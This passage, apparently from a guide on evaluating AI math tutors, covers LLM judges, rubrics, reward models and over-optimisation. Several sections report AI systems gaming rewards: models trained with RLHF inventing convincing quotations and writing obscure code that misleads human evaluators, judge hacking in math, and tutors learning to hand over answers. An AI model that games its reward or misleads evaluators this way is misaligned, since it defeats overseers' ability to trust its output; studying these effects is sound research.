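Even the correct hint contains claims that could have been wrong. "Not quite" means that x = 22/3 is incorrect, and "Look at your first step again" means that the mistake is in the first step. Testers can check both claims if they already know where the student went wrong.

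*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to test AI models on 2,004 student solutions with the first mistake already labelled. The models had to say whether each solution was correct and find the first wrong step, and a program could mark their responses. GPT-4o solved 90% of the benchmark's word problems but scored only 0.37 out of 1 for locating mistakes. LearnLM 1.5 Pro, an earlier version of Google's teaching model, solved 94% and scored 0.57. Newer models may well do better, but a high score for solving problems is weak evidence that a tutor can find a student's mistake.

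This test shows whether a model can diagnose a mistake when asked to, but not whether its replies in a real conversation are correct. A person or an LLM judge has to check those.

### What to show an LLM judge

The material given to a judge can matter more than the choice of judge. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked three LLM judges whether each of 1,100 claims was supported by a source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the document, while the worst scored 0.775 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but their scores without the document were almost the same.

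A judge can't tell what a document says without seeing it. A capable judge can solve a mathematics problem itself, but it still has to see the problem. Without the student's equation, for example, it can't find the error in the friendly reply. To assess a tutoring turn, the judge needs the exercise, the student's work and the earlier conversation.

A reference answer helps a judge when a question has only one correct answer. On general questions of this kind, Kumar and colleagues raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 by showing it the reference answer. Part of the gain is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. On news summaries, a judge that saw the original article scored 0.769, but adding a correct human-written summary lowered this to 0.618. The judge began to flag accurate sentences that the reference summary didn't happen to include.

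This suggests giving a judge the worked solution to 3(x − 4) = 18 when it checks the mathematics, but not an example tutor reply when it assesses the teaching. Many different hints could help this student, and a judge might mark down a good one because it differs from the example.

Asking the judge for evidence also helps. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for every complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found almost as many real errors. An evaluation of tutoring could similarly require the judge to quote the line it thinks is wrong.

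Judge models are cheap to run. If each check takes 1,000 tokens of input and 300 of output, checking 1,000 replies would cost about $1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash or $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.8, at the prices Kumar and colleagues list.

### Judges still misgrade students' work

Even with a reference solution, judges can be poor at grading what students write. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 high school students' exam solutions to 14 problems. They gave four LLM judges each problem, its reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. They also had the judges grade 224 solutions that AI models had written while imitating students. The table shows how often each judge's mark differed from an expert's by two points or more:

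| Judge | AI-written solutions | Real students' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Ambiguity in the marking scheme doesn't explain this. A second person graded 50 of the students' solutions and never differed from the first expert by two points or more. With only 50 solutions, the true rate of such differences between human graders could be as high as about 6%, still far below the best judge's 26.3%.

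Mao and colleagues examined the 64 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro misgraded this badly. In 26, the judge got the seriousness of a mistake wrong, often by giving partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it missed gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Telling the judge to verify its work first made the results slightly worse, and rewriting the solutions in a standard format fixed only 11% of a set of badly misgraded ones.

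Awarding partial credit is harder than deciding whether a reply contains an error, so these percentages don't show how often a judge would be wrong when checking a tutor. A tutor's reply is also AI-written, which may make it easier to grade. But to tell whether the tutor diagnosed the mistake correctly, a judge has to follow the student's reasoning, which these judges struggled to do. Giving the judge a teacher's note of the student's first mistake, along with the reference solution, should help.

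### Judges without a reference

When nobody has prepared a solution, the judge has to work one out. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) built a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers, so that about 80% of the answers it rates at 0.8 should be right. On competition problems of mixed difficulty, a small AI model trained with this judge reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for one trained with the answer key.

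The judge was less reliable on problems that the small model usually got wrong. Its average estimate there was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so a developer who reported that average as the model's accuracy would overstate it by 11 points. A judge without a reference is therefore most likely to mislead on the hardest questions.

When errors are rare, a judge can flag more correct replies than wrong ones, with or without a reference. Suppose a tutor makes a mistake in 1% of its replies, and a judge catches 80% of mistakes but also flags 5% of correct replies. Out of 1,000 replies, the judge flags eight real errors and about 50 correct replies. Treating every flag as an error would give an error rate of nearly 6%, about six times the true rate. The judge is still useful, because a person can check about 58 flagged replies instead of reading all 1,000. That person should also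 read a random sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many errors the judge missed.

### Counting answers and next steps

The simplest measure of teaching is how often the tutor gives the answer away. A program can search each reply for x = 10, but it will miss a reply that does everything except the final division. It may also flag a reply that confirms an answer the student found alone. A person or an LLM judge can apply a fuller definition of giving the answer away.

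*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a count should catch. A student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2. One tutor replies that x is 5 and shows every step, which is correct and clear but leaves the student nothing to do. A better tutor would have the student substitute 2 and see what happens.

Scaffolding needs its own count. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) uses a short series of questions to decide whether a turn qualifies:

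1. Does the turn contain a question or task for the student?
2. Is it about a specific calculation, concept or step?
3. Does the tutor leave the student to answer it?
4. Would answering it move the student towards the solution?

A turn counts as scaffolding only if every answer is yes. The hint to our student passes, and the other two replies fail at the first question because they don't ask the student for anything. A turn can also count as both scaffolding and answer-giving, and subtracting one count from the other would hide this. For example, "The equation should be 3x − 12 = 18. What do you get if you add 12 to both sides?" gives the student a useful task but also supplies the step the student got wrong.

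Counts from single replies can miss problems that develop over a conversation. Hazra and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that what they call pedagogical harm rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in longer ones. They wrote the student's messages to push the tutor gradually towards bad teaching, so 77.8% isn't an estimate for ordinary lessons. Average harm across all their categories rose by only 6 to 11 percentage points. Still, a tutor that gives a good first hint may hand over the answer when the student asks again, so testers should include students who keep asking.

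The student's next message shows whether a hint led to any work. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) scored student uptake, or how far students answer the tutor's questions or try the step it suggests. It compared 9,490 conversations from four tutoring benchmarks and five chatbots that real students used. Uptake was lower among the chatbot users, who often ignored the tutor's question and asked for what they wanted. A test with a cooperative simulated student will therefore overstate how much work a tutor gets students to do.

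For our student, a stricter version would count a turn as successful if the next message contains a correct step that the tutor hadn't supplied. "3 and 11, so they're different" would count, but "Just tell me the answer" wouldn't. This is easy to measure once a school has real conversations, but it can't replace a test of learning, because a student can answer a series of trivial questions correctly and learn nothing. Neagu and colleagues also point out that ignoring a hint isn't always bad, because the student may have a different goal from the one the tutor assumed.

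### Rubrics with penalties

Counts cover one behavior at a time, while a rubric can cover everything that a good reply to a particular student should do. Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, in *TutorBench*, had subject experts write separate criteria for each of 1,490 tutoring situations in science, mathematics and computing. An LLM judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion. Important criteria are worth 5 points and minor ones 1 point, and serious faults such as revealing the final answer can cost 5 points. The score is

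score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the reply) / (sum of the positive weights)

One statistics task awards 5 points for explaining why the student should take a square root and 1 point for clear formatting, and deducts 5 points for revealing the answer. If those were the only criteria, a reply that did all three would score (5 + 1 − 5)/6, or 17%. The same reply would score 100% if it didn't reveal the answer.

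The same penalty matters much less in a longer rubric. If the positive criteria add up to 30 points, a reply that meets them all but reveals the answer scores 25/30, or 83%. TutorBench's rubrics have between 3 and 39 criteria, so the average score doesn't show how often a tutor gave answers away. Someone using such a rubric should separately report how often replies fail the criterion against revealing the answer.

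When applying the criteria, the judge agreed with individual experts 78% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another (75%). The main work is writing the rubrics, which contain more than 15,000 criteria in total.

A rubric can also penalize good teaching if it requires one reply to do everything. Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode, which is designed to teach through dialogue. It scored 46.9%, while GPT-5 used normally scored 55.3%. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question, so it met fewer criteria in a single turn. The researchers left it out of their main ranking for this reason, although they found that even its complete replies covered less.

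Judges of teaching may also respond to layout. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) describes training a small AI model with a reward for length, formatting and following instructions, but not for educational content. A judge then preferred the trained model's teaching to the original model's in 68% of comparisons. Some of that preference may be deserved, because better structure can make an explanation easier to follow, but the result shows that a teaching score can rise without any reward for better teaching. The matched-style tests described earlier are therefore as useful for a teaching rubric as for a helpfulness score.

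### What teachers thought the moment called for

Most rubrics reward hints everywhere, even when a student needs more help or is ready for a harder task. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues describe the TutorMoments project, in which 27 experienced math teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked the moments when the tutor had an important choice to make. For each one, the teachers explained whether the tutor should have made the task more accessible or pushed the student to think harder, for example by asking them to explain a correct answer.

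To test an AI model, the researchers stop a transcript at one of these moments and let the model take over as tutor. It writes three turns, with a simulated student replying in between. A language model then checks whether the tutor did what the teachers wanted and whether it helped more than necessary. The test used 260 moments that called for support and 260 that called for a push.

Each model ran once with a plain instruction to use what it knew about good tutoring, and once with an explanation of when to help and when to hold back:

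| AI model | Pushed the student when appropriate: plain | With explanation | Avoided helping too much: plain | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21% | 83% | 46% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 71% | 55% | 85% |
| GPT 5.5 | 5% | 53% | 17% | 67% |

The instructions made more difference than the choice of model, so a result for one set of instructions is weak evidence of how a tutor would perform with a different set. The longer instructions also described the behavior that the test measures, so some improvement is unsurprising.

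The original human tutors scored 18% and 50% on these measures. The teachers were looking for moments that could have gone better, so these scores don't show that AI models tutor better than people. Ai2 also notes that the scores measure the tutor's behavior, not whether a student learned anything.

Teachers don't always agree about when support or a push is appropriate, so the researchers used the majority view. When several teachers commented on the same moment, they were unanimous in 68% of cases about support and 63% about a push. The automatic scorer also makes errors. In a check against teachers' descriptions of human tutors, it found only 55% of the moments when a tutor had pushed the student, so the percentages for pushing may be too low. The scorer was Claude Opus 4.8, which is also one of the tutors in the table, and language models sometimes favor their own output.

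A school that wanted its own version would have to pay teachers, as Zhang and colleagues did at $35 to $45 an hour. But once teachers have labelled a set of moments, the school can reuse it for every new tutor or change of instructions.

### Reward models trained on teaching

A reward model can learn from teaching data instead of general preferences. Macina and colleagues trained a small 1.5-billion-parameter model on two kinds of preference pairs. Some pairs compared a teacher's probing question with steps from a written solution. Others came from MRBench, where the preferred reply was the one that met more of the eight teaching criteria.

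The model scored an expert's reply above a novice's in 84% of 482 pairs. General reward models did only slightly better than chance, and LLM judges with detailed teaching instructions stayed below 70%. But the test is easy for a model that has learned to favor hints. The experts wrote their replies by improving the novices' replies, and many of those were generic, as *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* points out.

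The training data also favors questions over solutions, so when a student is still stuck after two hints, this reward model might well score a third hint above the worked example the student needs. The model takes little enough compute to run on every reply, but its scores need checking in situations where the fuller reply is better.

Macina and colleagues used the reward model to compare AI tutors with human teachers. The table shows how often it preferred the AI model's reply, next to the share of word problems that the AI model solved:

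| AI model | Problems solved | Reply preferred to a teacher's: simple instructions | Detailed teaching instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 7% |
| SocraticLM (Qwen2.5-Math-7B retrained for tutoring) | 73% | 39% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% |

Macina and colleagues conclude that solving and teaching skill can trade off. The clearest evidence is SocraticLM, which scored 33 points higher for teaching and 15 lower for solving than the model it came from. Its score for judging whether a student's solution was correct also fell from 0.43 to 0.05. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. LearnLM was the best solver and tied for the best teaching result with simple instructions, and GPT-4o's teaching result rose by 32 points when its instructions changed. A developer who retrains a model to teach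 should measure its mathematics again.

### Separate columns instead of one total

The measures are most useful side by side. This illustrative table applies three of them to the replies our student might receive. The helpfulness scores are the invented reward-model scores from earlier.

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Mathematics correct? | Gives the answer away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly reply | 2.0 | No (x = 28/3) | Yes, an incorrect one |
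| Full solution | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Hint | 0.4 | Yes, with no final answer | No |

If we combine the columns into a single grade, the result depends on how we weight them, and there is no natural weight because the helpfulness score has no fixed scale. Suppose we start with the helpfulness score, add w points if the mathematics is correct, and add another w points if the reply doesn't give an answer away. The totals are 2.0 for the friendly reply, 1.5 + w for the full solution and 0.4 + 2w for the hint. The friendly reply has the highest total if w is less than 0.5, the full solution if w is between 0.5 and 1.1, and the hint if w is above 1.1.

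Totals can also hide differences between AI models. In TutorBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% overall and Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning scored 50%. On tasks that required a hint, Claude scored 59% and Gemini 50%, while Gemini was far ahead at assessing students' work. A school that wanted a tutor to give hints would have chosen Gemini based on the total, even though Claude did better on those tasks.

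Changing the weights doesn't always change the ranking. *MMTutorBench* (2025) found that its leading models stayed in the same order when it gave more weight to insight and to not revealing too much. That can happen when the better models are better at most things, but someone has to check the separate results to know whether they are.

Graders should cap a reply's grade at zero, whatever its other scores, if it gives a wrong answer, states a false rule or confirms a student's wrong step. Such a reply can teach the student something untrue, and a warm tone makes that no less harmful. The MRBench annotators followed a similar principle when they put factual correctness first. A harmless typing error shouldn't trigger the cap. Giving the answer shouldn't always trigger it either, because the student sometimes needs a solution.

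The cap should apply to each reply, not to the whole tutor. A tutor that makes one mistake in 1,000 replies should get zero only for the reply with the mistake. The school should also see the error rate separately, because a few serious errors among hundreds of good replies would barely lower the average of the capped grades.

A cap also makes false alarms more harmful. In the earlier example, the judge flagged about 50 correct replies and only eight wrong ones, so applying the cap automatically would have zeroed the grades of about six correct replies for every wrong one. An answer checker or a person should confirm each error before the cap is applied.

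## What the score stops showing once models are selected or trained on it

A score can pass every test described so far and still mislead once a developer uses it to pick answers or train an AI model. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so choosing high-scoring answers favors overrated answers as well as good ones. This can lead to over-optimisation, where a developer keeps pushing the score up after the quality it was meant to measure has stopped rising or begun to fall.

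### Why high scores overstate quality

Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose also that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance. This is a fairly good score, which would rank 75% of random pairs correctly. But if we choose an answer because it scores 2 units above average, we should expect it to be only 1 unit better than average. The other unit is error. In general,

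expected quality above average = score above average × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the error were a third of the variance of quality, the same answer would on average be 1.5 units better.

With errors like these, selecting answers by score makes the improvement look larger than it is but never makes answers worse. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 16 answers scores about 2.5 units above average and is about 1.25 units better than average.

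Quality can fall if the score badly overrates a few answers. Suppose 1% of answers outscore all the others but are 2 units worse than average. The table shows what happens as a developer picks from more answers:

| Answers to pick from | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.62 |

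A test on random pairs would barely detect the problem, because accuracy would drop only from 75% to about 73.5%. The best-of-K curves that Frick and colleagues measured on coding questions rose and then fell in the same way.

Training on the score can do more damage than selecting by it, because training changes what the AI model writes. A kind of reply that made up 1% of its answers before training can become its usual one.

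Choosing between versions of a model has a similar effect. If a developer builds ten versions of a tutor and publishes the highest score, that score probably overstates how good the tutor is. Scoring the chosen version again on new prompts removes the part of the overstatement that came from a lucky set of prompts, but not the part that came from a style bias, which will raise the new score too.

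### Whether people notice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of this with human evaluators. The researchers trained small AI models on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another with a reward model based on people's judgments of such arguments. In the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people check code.

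Thirty-five people then judged the reading answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which answers came from a trained model.

| Task and reward | Rise in answers judged correct | Evaluators' error rate: before training | After | Wrong answers judged correct: before training | After |
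|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The reading questions had two options, so an error rate of 48.2% is close to guessing. The earlier experiments on rater errors used models that had not been trained for the test, so they couldn't show the effect of such training.

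The trained reading model invented more convincing quotations and statistics to support its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, its wrong program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but was harder to catch than the untrained model's wrong program, which passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on whether their answers were correct, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

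Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the code for the reading task and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference. The code cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw no story at all. The AI model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded right.

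Chandna and colleagues repeated the training under the general reward model with the full stories, a newer AI model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall. They did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that the code cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but wrote in the LessWrong version of the post that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

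Wen and colleagues reply there that many developers cut long texts, and that people with little time can't check a long document either. That fairly describes some rating work, but the original paper didn't present the experiment that way. The reading result now looks like evidence about scorers that can't check an answer, and weaker evidence about ordinary training. Still, the evaluators had the full story and approved more wrong answers anyway.

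*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from mathematics, with an LLM judge in place of human evaluators. The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition-style problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They measured accuracy with an answer checker that was not used in the training. Accuracy rose from a little under 67% to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the judge's scores kept rising. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the checker's. By comparison, a model trained on the checker's verdicts peaked at about 77%.

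Without a checker, a developer could not have known when to stop. Looking for strange tricks would not have helped either if the errors resembled those in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of school math problems in which the answers that exploited the judge were "ordinary wrong solutions".

Training on a judge's scores doesn't always end this way. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, accuracy rose by 4.6 points and never fell between the checkpoints they tested. It rose most on the hardest problems, from 44.8% to 51.7%. Calibrating the judge on labelled answers may have helped, or the training may have stopped before any decline began.

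Qualities other than correctness can also suffer. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of an AI model's responses got the top satisfaction rating after the model was trained on human feedback, far more than before. On one of the study's benchmarks, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading.

### More specific scores can fail too

Training a model on a detailed rubric instead of a general helpfulness score can still make its answers less appropriate, even though each criterion describes something a good answer should contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this with medical questions. The training reward was a weighted sum of criteria that an LLM judge checked, much like the TutorBench score. On new questions, rubric coverage, the kind of score that the training was meant to raise, rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but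 appropriateness, which is based on separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

When someone wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Its answers were about four times as long as before training, but length alone doesn't explain the decline, because cutting answers by 42% didn't change their appropriateness. The researchers blame the weighted sum, because a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about emergency care and is much easier to write.

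Before any training, they found signs of this by editing the model's answers to 300 cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. For comparison, rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. Anyone with access to a score can easily run this kind of check. For our student, we could delete the line about the bracket from a good reply, add a study tip, and see whether the score goes up.

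Grouping the criteria gave better results than the weighted sum on both measures. The model earned points for a group only if it met every criterion in it and avoided a specified failure. After this training, it scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness, still well below the untrained model's 54.1 for appropriateness. LLM judges produced all of these figures, so we don't know whether physicians would see a decline of the same size. The damage also depended on the subject. In writing and dialogue, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model's answers.

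A score designed by education researchers can also fail. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026), in *The learner who does not learn*, asked an AI tutor to plan five activities for a student. Their metric checked whether each teaching choice suited the student's knowledge, goals and circumstances, and averaged the results. They replaced the 30 lowest-scoring plans with plans from an AI model trained to give the highest-scoring choices. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the average rating from 31 people with education degrees, who didn't know which plans had changed, fell from 4.46 to 3.03 out of 5. Their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

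The new plans made the same choices in all five activities. If f(a) is the score of activity a, the plan's score is

[f(a₁) + f(a₂) + f(a₃) + f(a₄) + f(a₅)] / 5

The highest possible score comes from using the single best activity five times. More accurate values of f wouldn't change that. A tutoring score that grades each hint separately has the same weakness, because a tutor could get full marks by repeating its best hint while the student remained stuck.

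The drop in ratings probably overstates the harm from repetition, because the new plans also had generic descriptions that no longer mentioned the student, and raters may have disliked those. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz conclude that a metric can be valid for measurement but unsafe for training. Their experiment doesn't show that this metric was ever valid, since its scores had no clear relationship with the ratings even before training. But about 90% of those early ratings were 4 or 5, so a relationship would have been hard to detect.

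Before training a tutor on a score, it helps to work out what output would get a perfect score. If one activity repeated five times would get it, nobody should train a tutor on that score.

### Rewards that improved tutors

Training can also make a tutor better by the measures that matter here, provided the reward makes answer-giving costly. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor through conversations with a simulated student. The reward was

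reward = share of the student's later attempts that are correct − λ if any LLM judge rejects the teaching

The student tried the same problem again with the conversation still visible. A larger λ means a larger penalty for poor teaching. The table shows some of the results:

| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
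| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor learned to tell the student the answer, which the student could copy. When trained with a penalty, it gave away fewer solutions than before training, and the student still improved more. A judge from a different model family counted the solutions given away, so the result doesn't depend on the judge used in training.

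Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test so that copying would no longer help. After the tutor discusses one problem, the simulated student tries a similar one and can see only its own side of the conversation. For our student, that would mean discussing 3(x − 4) = 18, hiding the tutor's messages, and then setting 5(x − 2) = 35. If the success rate improves from p before tutoring to q afterwards, the gain is

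(q − p) / (1 − p)

A rise from 20% to 60% is therefore a gain of 0.5, half of the possible improvement. The tutor receives this reward only if everything it said was correct and it didn't hand over the solution. (The researchers also reduced the reward for very long replies and reasoning.)

Rewarding a tutor only for the simulated student's gain didn't stop it from giving away answers. When Macina and colleagues removed the requirements that the tutor be correct and not hand over solutions, a small tutor model gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% under the full reward. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25, so a developer who reported only the gain would have missed the difference.

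Their largest tutor also did well on measures not used in its training. With plain instructions, it scored 0.96 for scaffolding on TutorMoments conversations, up from 0.60 before training. It asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often as before. But it stopped setting independent work, probably because each training conversation covered only one problem and the benefits of such work come later. It gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training.

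They also retested the 2025 tutor and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations. The model it came from did so in 93%, compared with 29.3% in the earlier study, so much of the difference must come from the test. Giveaway rates from different studies can't be compared directly. Neither project tested its tutors with real students, so the gains in learning are still predictions.

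### Errors that help training can spoil a measurement

An inaccurate score can sometimes train a better model than an accurate one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show why with a simplified model of training. The pressure to produce an answer more often is

pressure = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

An error in the reward for an answer that the AI model almost never writes has little effect. An error also tends to be harmless if the answer's reward stays below average, because training still makes that answer less likely.

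An error in the reward can even help training when a mediocre answer is common and the best answer is rare. Suppose an AI tutor gives a full solution (true reward 0.8) 10% of the time, a good hint (reward 1) 0.1% of the time, and a poor reply (reward −1) the rest of the time. The average reward is about −0.82. Training pushes towards each kind of reply in proportion to its frequency times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average, which is 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.162 for the full solution and 0.001 × 1.82 = 0.0018 for the hint. The push towards full solutions is about 90 times stronger, so the tutor can get stuck giving them for a long time. If the reward wrongly scores a full solution no higher than a poor reply, only the hint becomes more likely.

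The proofs assume a single prompt and a much simpler model than a real chatbot. Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Adjusting the usual accuracy measure to ignore errors that were probably harmless generally made it a better guide to which reward model would work best. Even so, its correlation with the improvement after training stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, which is itself a proxy.

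A reward's usefulness in training is therefore poor evidence that it measures quality well. For example, a reward that gives no credit for full solutions might produce a tutor that gives good hints. But if the same reward were published as a score, it would unfairly penalize a tutor that gives a worked example to a student who needs one.

### What to ask about a reported score

Before relying on a score, ask whether anyone trained, filtered or chose the model with that score or a close relative of it. The answer determines what else to measure:

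| How the developer used the score | What to measure as well |
|---|---|
| Only to report results | Correctness and teaching, as described in the previous section |
| To pick answers or filter training data | The same measures on high-scoring answers, compared with a random sample of answers |
| To choose between versions of the model | The chosen version on new prompts, with a measure that played no part in the choice |
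| To train the model | The same measures before, during and after training, and an unaided test for students if the claim is about learning |

A second scorer may share the training score's preference data, rubric or underlying language model, which makes it likely to make the same mistakes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores from a judge in the same family as the training judge also fell, but by less. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and nearly half afterwards, this judge passed answers that an unrelated judge failed. Checking a model with a similar scorer can therefore miss much of the decline in quality.

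The score also needs retesting on correct and incorrect answers from the trained model. If its pairwise accuracy is lower than it was before training, the model may have learned to write errors that the score doesn't detect. In that case, the score's accuracy on ordinary answers is no longer a good guide to its accuracy on the trained model's answers.

It is easier to check whether the mathematics got worse. With 500 checkable replies from each version, a fall from 90% to 85% correct would be about 2.4 standard errors, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. A rise in the helpfulness score over the same period would not make up for that fall.

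If a developer doesn't say how it used the score, it is safest to assume that the score influenced the model. Developers commonly use scores to pick answers and filter data, and neither use is visible in the finished model.

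## How to state what a score supports, with a worked example

Suppose two AI tutors answer the same 5,000 student messages, and a reward model gives tutor A a higher average score than tutor B. A developer could use this result to argue for any of five claims, each of which goes further beyond what the developer measured:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This reward model scores A's answers higher than B's | Scores on the same prompts, with the average difference, the win rate and a confidence interval |
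| People like the reward model's raters would prefer A's answers | A check that the score agrees with such people about answers from these two tutors |
| The intended users would prefer A's answers | Choices made by those users, on their own questions |
| A is more often correct | An answer checker, or expert grading of a random sample from each tutor |
| Students learn more from A | Randomly assigned students and a test without help |

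Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next. For example, students may prefer A because it gives them the answers, and the learning experiments described earlier suggest that some of them would then learn less.

Users' ratings of AI tutors are also a poor guide to whether those users get problems right. For *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers tackled competition mathematics problems with one of nine AI tutors and rated the tutor from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 8.2 and Phi-3 medium 5.7, but 79% of Phi-3 medium's users finished with the right answer, compared with 66% of Claude's. Across the nine tutors, the rank correlation between ratings and right answers works out at about 0.3. The percentages are rough, because each tutor had only 33 to 50 conversations and users chose their own problems.

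Direct evidence for a claim near the bottom of the table doesn't depend on the claims above it. For example, a school that has already run a good learning experiment doesn't need the reward model's score.

### Validity belongs to a use

Specialists in educational testing have faced this problem for decades, because an exam mark can support different conclusions. A good mark in algebra might mean that a student learned this term's material, is ready for the next course, or would make a good engineer. Michael Kane, whose 2013 account of validity is widely used, argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) summarizes his view that more ambitious claims need more evidence. We therefore can't say whether a reward model's score is valid until we specify what it is for.

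*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies Kane's account to machine learning. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw and the conditions it depends on. They then gather evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion to fit. For the claim that the intended users would prefer A's answers, the conditions might be:

- The score agrees with these users' choices.
- The test prompts resemble their questions.
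- Nobody has trained either tutor on the score, which could have led to over-optimisation.

If the developer can only show that the score agrees with crowdworkers, the claim has to be about people like those crowdworkers.

According to *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024), the conditions form a chain, and the argument fails if one early link has no evidence, even if the evidence for the other links is strong. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that AI poses a further difficulty because different groups often produce the links in separate studies. For example, Preference Proxy Evaluations can show that a score agrees with visitors to a chatbot website, and another study might find that students work harder with a tutor they like. Both results could be sound, but they don't connect because the website's visitors are not the students.

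*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no single accuracy threshold establishes validity, and that the evidence required should depend on how serious and how reversible the errors are. For example, a score that agrees with teachers 75% of the time might be good enough to choose which of two drafts a teacher sees first, but it would be weak support for choosing a tutor that thousands of students will use unsupervised. The paper makes the provider responsible for supplying evidence about what the system can do, and the organisation using the system responsible for showing that this evidence applies to its own setting.

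Developers of AI benchmarks often skip basic comparisons. The review *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that only 146 of 451 benchmark papers compared models' results with human performance.

### Why a score can misjudge answers and still rank models correctly

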